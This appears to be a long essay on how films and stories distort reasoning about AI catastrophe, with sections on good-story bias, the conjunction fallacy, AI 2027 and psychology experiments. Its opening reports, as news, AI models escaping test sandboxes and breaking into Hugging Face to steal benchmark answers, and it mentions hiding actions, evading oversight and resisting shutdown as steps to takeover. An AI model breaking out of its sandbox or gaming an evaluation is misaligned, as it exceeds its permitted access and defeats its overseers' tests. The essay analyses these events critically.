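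### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from the company's closed test system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the benchmark they were being tested on. The technology newsletter Platformer called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from tests and gained unauthorised access to real computers. Both companies paused some evaluations.

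In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) reports a mundane explanation from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. According to Mitchell, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

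Other people told the same event very differently. Wright (2026) describes in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel turned it into the rise and fall of three bot "civilizations". Ball objects to news reports that the model had "gone rogue", which he thinks made it sound like a serial killer. He also objects to an OpenAI-commissioned report that gave the agents office jobs such as "coordinators" and "recruiters". In his view, all this language draws attention away from the company responsible.

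The mechanism of the event is fairly simple. Stolen answers would raise the models' score, and nothing blocked the way out. A year earlier, this would have been a failure story that resembled many films about escapes from laboratories. That resemblance would have been a poor reason to reject it, although we can't tell from one famous case how often such stories come true.

### What Coxon claimed

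On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted seven messages on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt".

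Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate above 10 percent within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei and Coxon still differed over what to do. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei's plan did not involve halting training.

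In his posts, Coxon reports what his colleagues believe and predicts that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He doesn't set out the steps by which everyone would die. According to Ball, when CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he regarded such incidents as warning shots that had made it more feasible for American labs to agree to slow down.

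Several colleagues confirmed the testimony, so it is strong evidence of what people in the labs think. How strong it is as evidence about extinction depends on why they think it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has himself put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Paddo calls Hubinger's figure a prior instead of a measurement. Hearing that prior should shift other people's somewhat if it reflects experience with unreleased models, but not if films shaped it. Hubinger's post didn't explain how the number was derived, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced it.

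### What the critics argued

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Coxon two days after the resignation. His subtitle includes the phrase "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", and he describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as entertaining science fiction. But his argument would be just as strong without those phrases.

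Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. He says they aren't superintelligent yet, though he presumes they eventually will be. He argues that even if they had the motive and the intelligence, and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how that leads to every human dying. He says he has never seen anyone from the "Doomer" camp address this with sophistication. He adds that Doomers are imagining a war between people and machines while knowing nothing about how wars work.

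This is a fair demand, especially of a prediction with a date, since extinction by 2030 requires every step to happen within about four years. A defender could reply that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a computer program must first acquire a means of killing people. The reply therefore depends on showing that a superintelligent system could do so. Marcus's argument bears mainly on extinction in the near future and much less on a later or smaller disaster, and he accepts that AI carries many real risks. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he disputes Coxon's timing but calls Coxon's account of the labs plausible.

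Other researchers have been more specific about the missing means. Business Insider collected their views on 16 September, and 凤凰网's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026) summarises its article in Chinese. Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesisers and worked on engineering viruses, said that if an AI designed a deadly virus, somebody would still have to assemble the genetic sequence in a laboratory and use it to produce virus particles. A long series of tests would follow, to find out whether the virus replicates, spreads, evades the immune system and stays dangerous. Those properties depend on complicated biology, so nobody can simply design them at a computer. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who heads a university in Abu Dhabi, likewise said that having a blueprint for a virus is completely different from making one.

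These arguments would be just as strong if no film had ever featured a man-made plague. They make a quick, purely digital route to extinction much less likely. They don't rule out an AI that hires or deceives people to do the laboratory work. The researchers say that an AI would need access to equipment, money, computer systems or people. Investigators can study how easily it could get that access, for instance by finding out how carefully companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers.

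According to the same article, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said the debate about existential risk has drifted too far into science fiction. That remark by itself gives no reason to change one's estimate of the risk. He also said the Hugging Face incident was essentially an agent carrying out a cybersecurity task in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that was not secure enough. This is a claim about how the incident happened, and it fits Mitchell's account, but it doesn't make the incident unimportant. Poor security explains how the models got out, but not why they went looking for answers on another company's servers. Careless engineering could also be one of the steps in a failure story.

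The incident proves that AI agents will sometimes break into other people's systems to do better at a task. It is much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in like this was 90 percent likely if people will eventually lose control of AI and 60 percent likely if they won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 5 percent estimate of losing control to about 7 percent. According to Axios, an AI that escaped control would also have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems couldn't cause such a loss of control.

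In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in Prospect, Ball writes that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In the September article, he asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10 percent and complained that no journalist seemed curious.

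His question about the number is a good one. The argument about framing explains why audiences believe the industry's warnings, and is a reason to give those warnings less weight. As with the borrowed film plot, doing so returns listeners to the estimate they held before hearing the warning. The argument can't show that the danger is small, since a company can frame a true claim to suit itself. Ball applies his argument in both directions, and is as scornful of the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Applied consistently, the argument would also give less weight to Gomez's word, since he runs an AI company and has an interest in keeping customers calm.

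### Do these stories distract from present harms?

Many critics add that extinction stories draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Gomez called them a distraction from "real risks" in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives grow rich. At a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras saw such stories as marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. This criticism concerns the effects of telling a story, so it could be correct even if the story were true.

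In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction.

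The experiments are good evidence that fear of extinction does not crowd out fear of fraud or discrimination. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants read only a few headlines. They also measured what individuals worry about, while critics such as Ball are at least as concerned with what journalists cover and what legislators do. Newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited, while worry may not be. One test of whether extinction warnings displace other topics there would be to compare how much of each went to fraud, surveillance and other present harms before and after Coxon's posts.

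## How fiction supplies the plot of a failure story

People who have never thought about how AI could fail can usually describe an AI disaster, because they have seen one in a film. Writers choose events that make a good story, and audiences remember the most striking ones. When someone later asks them what could go wrong with AI, they think of the plot they remember first, and they may not examine any other possibility.

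According to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky named the fallacy of reasoning from fictional evidence in a 2003 talk. The definition there mentions that writers select their material as well as inventing it, and the selection matters as much as the invention. A medical lecturer may invent a patient to show students a typical case, and the students can safely learn from it. But screenwriters have little reason to invent a typical case, since few people would pay to see it.

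### What makes a good plot

In 1990 John Cramer, a physicist who also writes science fiction, listed several ways good storytelling conflicts with accurate prediction. A story needs conflict, and a technology that is too powerful spoils the suspense. The future has to look enough like the present for readers to understand it. The writer must follow a few characters, although thousands of people play key parts in a real technological revolution. Characters can't be much more intelligent than the writer, which is a serious handicap in a story about superhuman AI.

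The economist Robin Hanson drew up a longer list in *Biases Of Fiction*, using a writing teacher's advice to beginners. Fictional people have simpler motives than real people, show their intentions more clearly, and are more likely to fight when they meet resistance. Open conflict is more common in fiction, and events follow from the characters' plans, whereas chance and large social forces have much more influence in real life. Hanson adds that good deeds bring rewards more often in stories than in the world.

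This is writing advice rather than a count of what stories contain, but it helps explain the usual plot of films about AI.

| Common in films | How it helps the story | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A single machine villain | The audience can follow one opponent | Harm from many ordinary systems in many hands |
| A sudden awakening | The plot has a clear beginning | Abilities that grow gradually from one version to the next |
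| Resentment of people | Everyone understands the motive | A system that does harm while carrying out its task |
| Open war | The conflict is visible | Failures that people don't notice, or notice too late |
| Human victory | The heroes' efforts pay off | Disasters that nobody can reverse |

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes several disasters that fit the right-hand column. In one, someone asks a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Another category, "whimpers", covers cases in which an advanced civilisation changes gradually and irreversibly until the things people value have almost disappeared. A whimper can happen without a villain or a battle, and might take longer than any character's lifetime.

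### Good-story bias

Bostrom introduced good-story bias in the same paper. He writes that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from films, television and novels, scenarios that make good stories will seem familiar, and people will overestimate how likely they are. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. He thinks this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Since people never see it, they may dismiss it as far-fetched.

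He infers that people who suspect this bias in themselves may want to give dull scenarios more credence and dramatic ones less. This would shift probability towards existential risks that are hard to turn into a story that sells, and might also raise the probability of existential risks as a group.

Correcting for the influence of films can raise or lower a person's estimate of the total risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of a robot war at 8 percent and the chance of an unnoticed, gradual loss of control at 2 percent. If films have doubled the first figure and a lack of films has halved the second, both should be 4 percent, and the total falls from 10 percent to 8. If the lack of films has instead cut the second figure to a quarter of what it should be, the corrected figures are 4 and 8 percent, and the total rises to 12. Bostrom had no measurements to settle whether the total should rise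 or fall, and he described the research on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous.

Dull scenarios also include those without a disaster, in which companies adopt AI slowly, some projects fail, engineers repair the faults, and people get used to it. A sceptic can therefore use Bostrom's argument against him, by arguing that people should distrust their feeling that a hostile AI is likely because it provides the conflict a plot needs. This is a fair objection to an estimate that came from films, but it doesn't apply to one that came from experiments or from reasoning about incentives.

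Bostrom's own ranking of the causes of sudden extinction shows how hard good-story bias is to diagnose. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. In that scenario, someone releases bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. It would make a spectacular film, and nobody has built such robots in the 24 years since. But Bostrom gave technical reasons, such as that a destructive robot seemed considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, and he offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. Even if the ranking was wrong, good-story bias may not be the reason.

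### "The Matrix: Yes or No?"

Yudkowsky accepts that fiction has these distortions, but argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that correcting for them is not enough, because stories don't use probability distributions. In his parody of one that does, the hero boarding an alien spacecraft carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 percent. A real novelist has to choose one weapon. The characters may not know what is going on, but the author can't answer "I don't know" when the plot needs a fact. Once the author has fixed all the details, the title gives them a short name, and "The Matrix" starts to seem like a single idea.

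Yudkowsky calls the future in *The Matrix*, where AIs keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities. Twenty bits can pick out one book in a library of a million. A hundred bits can pick out one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros.

Evidence can be measured in bits, each of which doubles the odds. If the odds start at 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, 98 bits of evidence raise them to 1 to 4, or 20 percent, which makes the idea worth discussing. Only seven more bits raise them to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find out which possibility deserves attention. People who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped that step, and their yes-or-no question makes a very specific possibility sound like one of only two.

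The figure of 100 is illustrative, since nobody has counted the details. Film plots also aren't random, and a screenwriter who talks to engineers may supply a few of the missing bits. The argument is much weaker against a claim as general as "an AI system could cause a disaster that nobody wanted", which takes far fewer bits to single out.

A remembered plot also affects which questions people ask. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if it had to resemble one of them. According to Yudkowsky, people who start from *The Matrix* think about robot armies and ask who will win, rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI could have. When someone mentions connecting brains to computers, people think of the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, and wonder whether the future will contain them. A better question is how anyone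 knows that such a connection would make people less kind.

Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had the most advanced technology but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised he was defending the abilities of a man who did not exist. The only evidence was that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what he expected to happen.

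Professionals can also borrow from fiction. In a chapter on forecasting biological weapons, Lentzos and colleagues describe imagination and popular culture as a significant but understudied part of official threat assessments.

### A well-researched film and a real pandemic

The 2011 film *Contagion* shows how much drama can distort a story even when the writer tries to get the science right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the makers of ‘Contagion’ saw an outbreak like coronavirus coming* (2020), the screenwriter Scott Z. Burns spent months researching pandemics and recruited several epidemiologists to help. In late January 2020 the film entered the top ten iTunes rentals, so many people had its plot fresh in their minds as the coronavirus spread.

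*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the film's outbreak with the real one. The film's virus kills 25 to 30 percent of infected people in every age group, often within 48 hours. It infects large numbers of people in every country within weeks, and society nearly collapses. According to the essay, the real virus had a fatality rate between 0.005 and 1 percent for people under 70 and usually took at least two weeks to kill. About four months passed between the first infection and lockdowns around the world, and the disorder was mostly panic buying and shortages of goods such as toilet paper.

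The film's outbreak was faster, deadlier and more chaotic, as good-story bias would predict. But the comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out people over 70, who were most at risk from the real virus. It also leaves out what the film got right. A Lifehacker writer who watched the film in February 2020 thought the idea of Americans wearing masks, or of schools and shops closing for months, was far too dramatic, but both soon happened. The writer had also learned from the film about contact tracing and how long it takes to produce a vaccine. The film was a very poor forecast of the death rate, but a viewer who dismissed it as fiction would have been wrong about masks.

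The essay suggests three questions to ask about a prediction. Could it be the plot of a successful book or film? Would it mean living in "interesting" times? Is it supposed to come true in the next three or four decades? If all the answers are yes, the essay recommends being a little more sceptical. But in 2019, all three answers would have been yes for a forecast that a pandemic would close the world's schools. The answers can show why someone might want to believe a prediction, but they give little indication of whether it is true.

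### Why added detail persuades

The experiment about a diplomatic break and an invasion of Poland illustrates what Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) calls the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination more probable than one of its parts. According to Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy*, the subjects were 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes attending a forecasting congress in July 1982. Each analyst saw only one of the two statements, so nobody compared the combination directly with one of its parts. The likely explanation is that an invasion supplies a cause for the break, and the two together fit people's idea of how a crisis unfolds. Tversky and Kahneman also found the fallacy when the same people judged both statements, and among experts as well as lay people.

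Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people simply use the word "probable" loosely by offering students a bet. They would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones repeatedly, and a student would win $25 if the sequence he or she had chosen turned up. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front. The shorter one is the better bet, because it turns up whenever the longer one does. It has a chance of about 0.8 percent in any five rolls, while the longer one has a chance of about 0.5 percent in any six. Most students chose the longer one, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

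One reader defended the analysts, arguing that those who saw only the diplomatic break might not have thought of an invasion of Poland, so those who were told of this possible cause could reasonably give a higher figure. Another commenter, in the discussion of *Conjunction Fallacy*, pointed out that the experiment doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. Someone who gives the break alone 1 percent and the break with an invasion 3 percent could become consistent by raising the first figure, lowering the second, or doing some of both.

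Both objections apply to AI failure stories. A vivid detail may make listeners overrate a story, or may draw their attention to a danger they had underrated. They can find out which by asking where the detail came from. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky imagines a futurist describing an arms race with China, and interrupts to ask how the futurist knows it will be China.

### Eight details and two core steps

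Consider an invented failure story with eight parts:

1. A company trains an AI system whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended.
2. The system gains control of enough computers that nobody can switch it off.
3. The company is American.
4. All this happens before 2030.
5. The system gets out through a flaw in a cloud provider's software.
6. It pays for computers with stolen cryptocurrency.
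7. It hires a biologist who doesn't know who the client is.
8. A rival laboratory discovers the plan two days too late.

Suppose each part has a 70 percent chance of being true, given that all earlier parts are true. The chance of the whole story is 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent. The chance of the first two parts, which are the core of the story, is 0.7², or 49 percent.

People who find every step of the story likely should still think the whole story very unlikely. They can easily miss this, because each new detail makes the scene easier to picture. Critics can make the opposite mistake and reject the core of the story because one detail is wrong. Proving that no system could steal cryptocurrency reduces the chance of the full story from 6 percent to zero, but the core still has a 49 percent chance, because the system might pay for its computers another way or steal them.

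Showing that the second part is impossible would be different, because the core requires it. The same goes for whatever turns a loss of control into a disaster. Suppose that once the core has happened, there are four mutually exclusive routes to mass death, each with a 10 percent chance. The total chance of mass death is then 49 percent of 40 percent, or about 20 percent. Ruling out an engineered virus would lower it to about 15 percent, and ruling out all four routes would lower it to zero. So Levskaya's points about laboratory work count heavily against a story that relies on a virus, but much less against the general worry.

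Multiplying the probabilities of a story's details can also mislead. A year before the break-in at Hugging Face, anyone who described it with the right companies, month and motive would have had to give that description a tiny probability. Real events are always that detailed, so the improbability of one exact story does not make it unlikely that something similar will happen. People who hear several vivid stories can also overestimate their chances, giving them probabilities that add up to more than one. Multiplication also applies to reassuring stories. "Progress will slow down, companies will then cooperate, and regulators will catch the remaining problems" combines three claims, and if each has a 70 percent chance, the whole story has a 34 percent chance.

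### AI 2027 and the story of Sable

People who warn of AI catastrophe have written some very detailed stories. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025, follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain almost month by month as its AI systems take over more of its research. Staff find evidence that the newest system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the company keeps using it, and AI systems later kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

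Yudkowsky and Soares devote one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to an imaginary AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and eventually causes human extinction.

Unlike in the usual film, the machines in both stories don't resent anyone, they hide what they are doing, and there is no long war for people to win. But both stories still have several features from Hanson's and Cramer's lists. A few characters and systems make the important decisions, and elaborate plans mostly work. The outcome of *AI 2027* depends on a committee's vote, which is convenient for a plot, but a real loss of control might involve dozens of companies and no single moment of decision.

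*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* describes expecting the book to be full of evidence for its title and instead finding "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with long parables. It adds that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, criticizes research on existential risk more broadly. He thinks science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because it is drama for popular consumption. He calls Bostrom's writing about the far future "replete with science-fictional tropes".

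Counting tropes has the same weakness as any other argument from resemblance. Grba makes a better, more specific objection when he complains that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. Bostrom does devote a chapter to possible routes, so the dispute is about whether those routes would work, which evidence could help settle.

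The charge against the Sable story is correct for one way of reading it. Sable wins because Yudkowsky and Soares decided that it would, so readers who become more confident of extinction because Sable causes it in the story are treating an invented event as an observation. They can correct for this by setting the story aside and judging how convincing the rest of the book is. The critics think the rest is vague, but to show that they need to answer its arguments, and pointing out that it contains parables isn't enough.

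Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable as one way things could go, and they are confident about the ending but not the route. *AI 2027* defends concreteness more directly. It says that writing out the whole scenario revealed questions and connections that would otherwise have been missed, and that specific predictions let people check years later who was right. It also comes with separate forecasts of things like computing power and the speed of AI research, so critics can dispute those without arguing about the plot.

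This is a good defence of *AI 2027*, which will be plainly wrong if AI systems still do little of the research at leading companies when 2027 ends. It helps the Sable story less. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already says that the story's details don't matter, so a mistaken detail can't count against the book's view. That disclaimer is reasonable, because the core claim is more likely to be true than any detailed version of it, but it means that the story doesn't test the claim.

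The details that let experts find a weak step also make the story more convincing to everyone else, a drawback that the defence of concreteness leaves out. The title *AI 2027* made this worse, because many readers took it as a firm date. The authors later explained that 2027 was the year they considered most likely when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. If someone gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and no other year more than 10 percent, the event probably won't happen in 2027.

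### The dispute over Klurl and Trapaucius

In 2025 Yudkowsky published a dialogue between two alien machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, about whether the primitive "fleshlings" on a distant planet could ever become dangerous. Trapaucius is sure they couldn't. Klurl keeps suggesting ways they might, and many of these turn out to be right, because the planet is Earth and the fleshlings are humans. Yudkowsky introduced the piece as nonfiction in the form of a fictional dialogue, but some readers accused him of generalizing from fictional evidence, a fallacy he had named himself.

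The main critic argued that Klurl is right only by coincidence. Klurl makes narrow guesses without good reasons, and they come true because the author took them from human history. The critic wrote a parody in which one character worries that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888, dismisses every objection as silly, and turns out to be right. The parody makes that character look wise, though a reader would learn nothing from it about random numbers.

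A defender replied that Klurl never predicts those particular outcomes and only says that Trapaucius shouldn't rule them out. The defender added that the examples aren't fictional evidence because they really happened. The critic answered that prayers and lottery wins are real too, but a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is still fictional evidence for the power of prayer. The defender agreed, because most people who pray to win the lottery don't, but said that a story in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair, because that is what usually happens.

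By this standard, whether a story is fair depends on what usually happens, and that is what people disagree about when they disagree about AI. The defender is right that human history refutes Trapaucius's certainty, since one real case shows that something can happen, though not how often. One commenter remarked that if someone had started life on many planets like Earth, very few might have produced a technological civilisation. The dialogue is therefore a sound counterexample to "this can't happen", but its ending encourages readers to conclude that "this will probably happen", for which it is poor evidence.

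Another reader pointed out that people who think current AI systems are fairly safe argue that companies have trained their models to follow instructions, and that this training carries over well enough to new situations. They don't usually argue, as Trapaucius does, that obedience is the natural state of any mind. The dialogue doesn't address the argument about training, and only studies of real models can show whether it is correct.

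### Evidence and insight

Fiction may be useful to people who think about AI even if fictional events aren't evidence. In *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, a 2010 reply to Yudkowsky, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that fiction can provide insight even when it provides little evidence. One main form of insight, in his account, is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but that deserves more than a negligible prior probability. A reasoner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need such insights, because it would already have considered every hypothesis. People haven't, so a novel can improve their thinking by introducing a new hypothesis, even if it gives them no information about the world.

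A reader of Dai's essay gave an example from *Terminator 2*, in which machines send a killer robot called the T-1000 back in time to murder a boy. The robot gave this reader an early idea of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently, which later helped the reader understand optimisation without human feelings. The reader kept this idea without believing the plot, because a real T-1000 would have succeeded as soon as it had a clear view of the boy, and the machines could have sent a nuclear bomb instead. For another reader, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* at first seemed to offer an amazingly useful new perspective, but the reader later decided that it had caused too much paranoia.

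Dai left open how to tell a real insight from a distraction. One commenter suggested that a hypothesis gains a little credibility when somebody proposes it, because that person has probably thought about it first. This is reasonable if the person was trying to work out what would happen, but much less so if they needed an exciting ending for a story. Another commenter said that hypotheses about the future should come from serious analysis instead of storytelling, and that this is the difference between *The Terminator* and the paperclip-making AI. The paperclip story is just as invented as the film, but Bostrom uses it to isolate one mechanism, a powerful system with a goal that leaves people out. Someone who understands that mechanism can look for it in real systems without mentioning paperclips.

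## What experiments show about fiction and public views of AI

Someone can picture a robot uprising in detail and still think it will never happen, so researchers have to measure what people can imagine separately from what they expect. Many studies of science fiction measure whether people support a technology or feel that an issue affects them, rather than either of these.

### Does imagining an event make it seem likelier?

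*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election. Some students imagined Jimmy Carter winning, and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

Earlier experimenters had found that people who explain how a hypothetical event could happen come to think it more likely, presumably because they have worked out causes for it. Carroll suspected that people don't need to work out causes, and that an event seems more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine, which would be an example of the availability heuristic. Some of the students were also asked to explain the result they had imagined, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only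 imagined it.

Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of its record. So the effect was not very dependable, even for two closely related forecasts.

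These results somewhat support the idea that people absorb expectations from fiction, since a film also makes viewers picture events they know are invented. But both outcomes of the 1976 election were realistic, and a student without a firm opinion could easily lean either way. Someone who gives an AI takeover one chance in a thousand may change that estimate much less after picturing it.

Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues review similar results in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985). People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

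The paper's own experiment used an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to imagine, and others were given symptoms that were hard to imagine. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it was less likely. Other researchers later got a similar result with the same invented disease, but when they labelled the symptoms as those of AIDS, ease of imagining made no significant difference. People may rely less on ease of imagining when they already know something about a danger.

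The result for hard-to-imagine symptoms suggests that people will underrate failure stories they can't easily picture, such as a gradual loss of control through thousands of ordinary business decisions, as good-story bias would predict. It doesn't suggest that people reject stories for resembling films, because those stories are the easiest to picture.

A more recent experiment found no effect of vivid imagining on perceived risk. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, registered their predictions in advance and then had 170 students at the University of Bergen think about climate change. Half imagined themselves in particular situations, such as driving onto a flooded road or bathing in a lake with dangerous bacteria. The others thought in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures might change. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated their personal risk from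 floods at 4.75 and the second group at 4.89. For extreme temperatures, the ratings were 6.16 and 6.07.

This doesn't refute Carroll, because Bø and Wolff asked how risky the events were, not how probable, and people who judge risk often think mainly about how bad an outcome would be. The students who thought in general terms also reported fairly vivid thoughts (5.17 out of 7, against 5.51 for the other group), so the two groups did not think very differently. In a pilot survey, tourists who found an event easier to imagine tended to judge it more probable, with a correlation of 0.44, but that could also be because people find it easier to imagine what they already expect.

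The effect may depend on who is imagining the scenario. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites a 2021 study in which imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission selectively among older adults. The replication that FORRT records offers little evidence on this, since it repeated the letter experiment and did not measure what people expect to happen.

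Detail can also make a danger seem less likely. In thirteen experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people lowered their estimate of an outcome's probability after learning the probability of each separate pathway to it. Each pathway is less likely than the outcome as a whole, and the small numbers seem to lower the overall estimate. Someone told that four routes to mass death each have a 10 percent chance, as in the earlier example, may estimate the total risk at less than the correct 40 percent. An analyst who gives the probability of every route may therefore sound less alarming than a novelist who describes only one.

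### What readers learn from false statements in stories

People can also take specific beliefs from fiction. In three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then took a general knowledge test. Readers used both kinds of statement in their answers, and reading the stories repeatedly increased the effect. They were aware of using the stories, but reading also made them more likely to believe they had already known the answers, including false answers that people rarely gave without having read the story.

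Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that students relied on errors in the stories just as much when they had been warned about them. Simplifying the stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, did not reduce this reliance either. Fazio and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, found that people picked up errors about facts they already knew as often as errors about facts they didn't, even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence.

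These experiments are strong evidence that people absorb facts from fiction, but they did not test forecasts. A viewer could leave *2001* believing that a computer would resist shutdown only if it feared death, without expecting any computer to kill its crew. That belief might even lead the viewer to reject the coffee-fetching story, on the grounds that a coffee robot can't be afraid.

In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007), 81 people read either a story containing true and false statements or a control story. The false statements had a large effect on readers' beliefs immediately afterwards, and a larger one in a group that answered two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after finishing the story, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter take this as a sign that readers had merged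 the story's claims with their knowledge of the world. One possible reason is that people forget where they heard a claim before they forget the claim. The size of the increase is uncertain because the participants were split across two stories and two testing times, leaving only about 20 people in each group. Nearly all research on fiction and belief has measured only short-term effects, according to the conference paper *Our House of Cards*.

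Films about machines can evidently make people more welcoming of them as well as more afraid. In a later experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 people either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his service robot, or a film about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of humanlike robots. A clearer idea went with a stronger sense of connection to such robots, which in turn went with more willingness to buy or use one. The results were much the same two weeks later.

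Science fiction may also persuade less than other fiction. Appel and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Rapp and others placed the same kind of information in fantastic stories and in everyday ones. Readers used information from both to answer questions about the real world, but they relied less on the fantastic stories. This resembles the "only fiction" reaction, in which people discount a claim because it reminds them of a strange story, but Rapp's readers were discounting information from the story itself.

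### "Killer robots"

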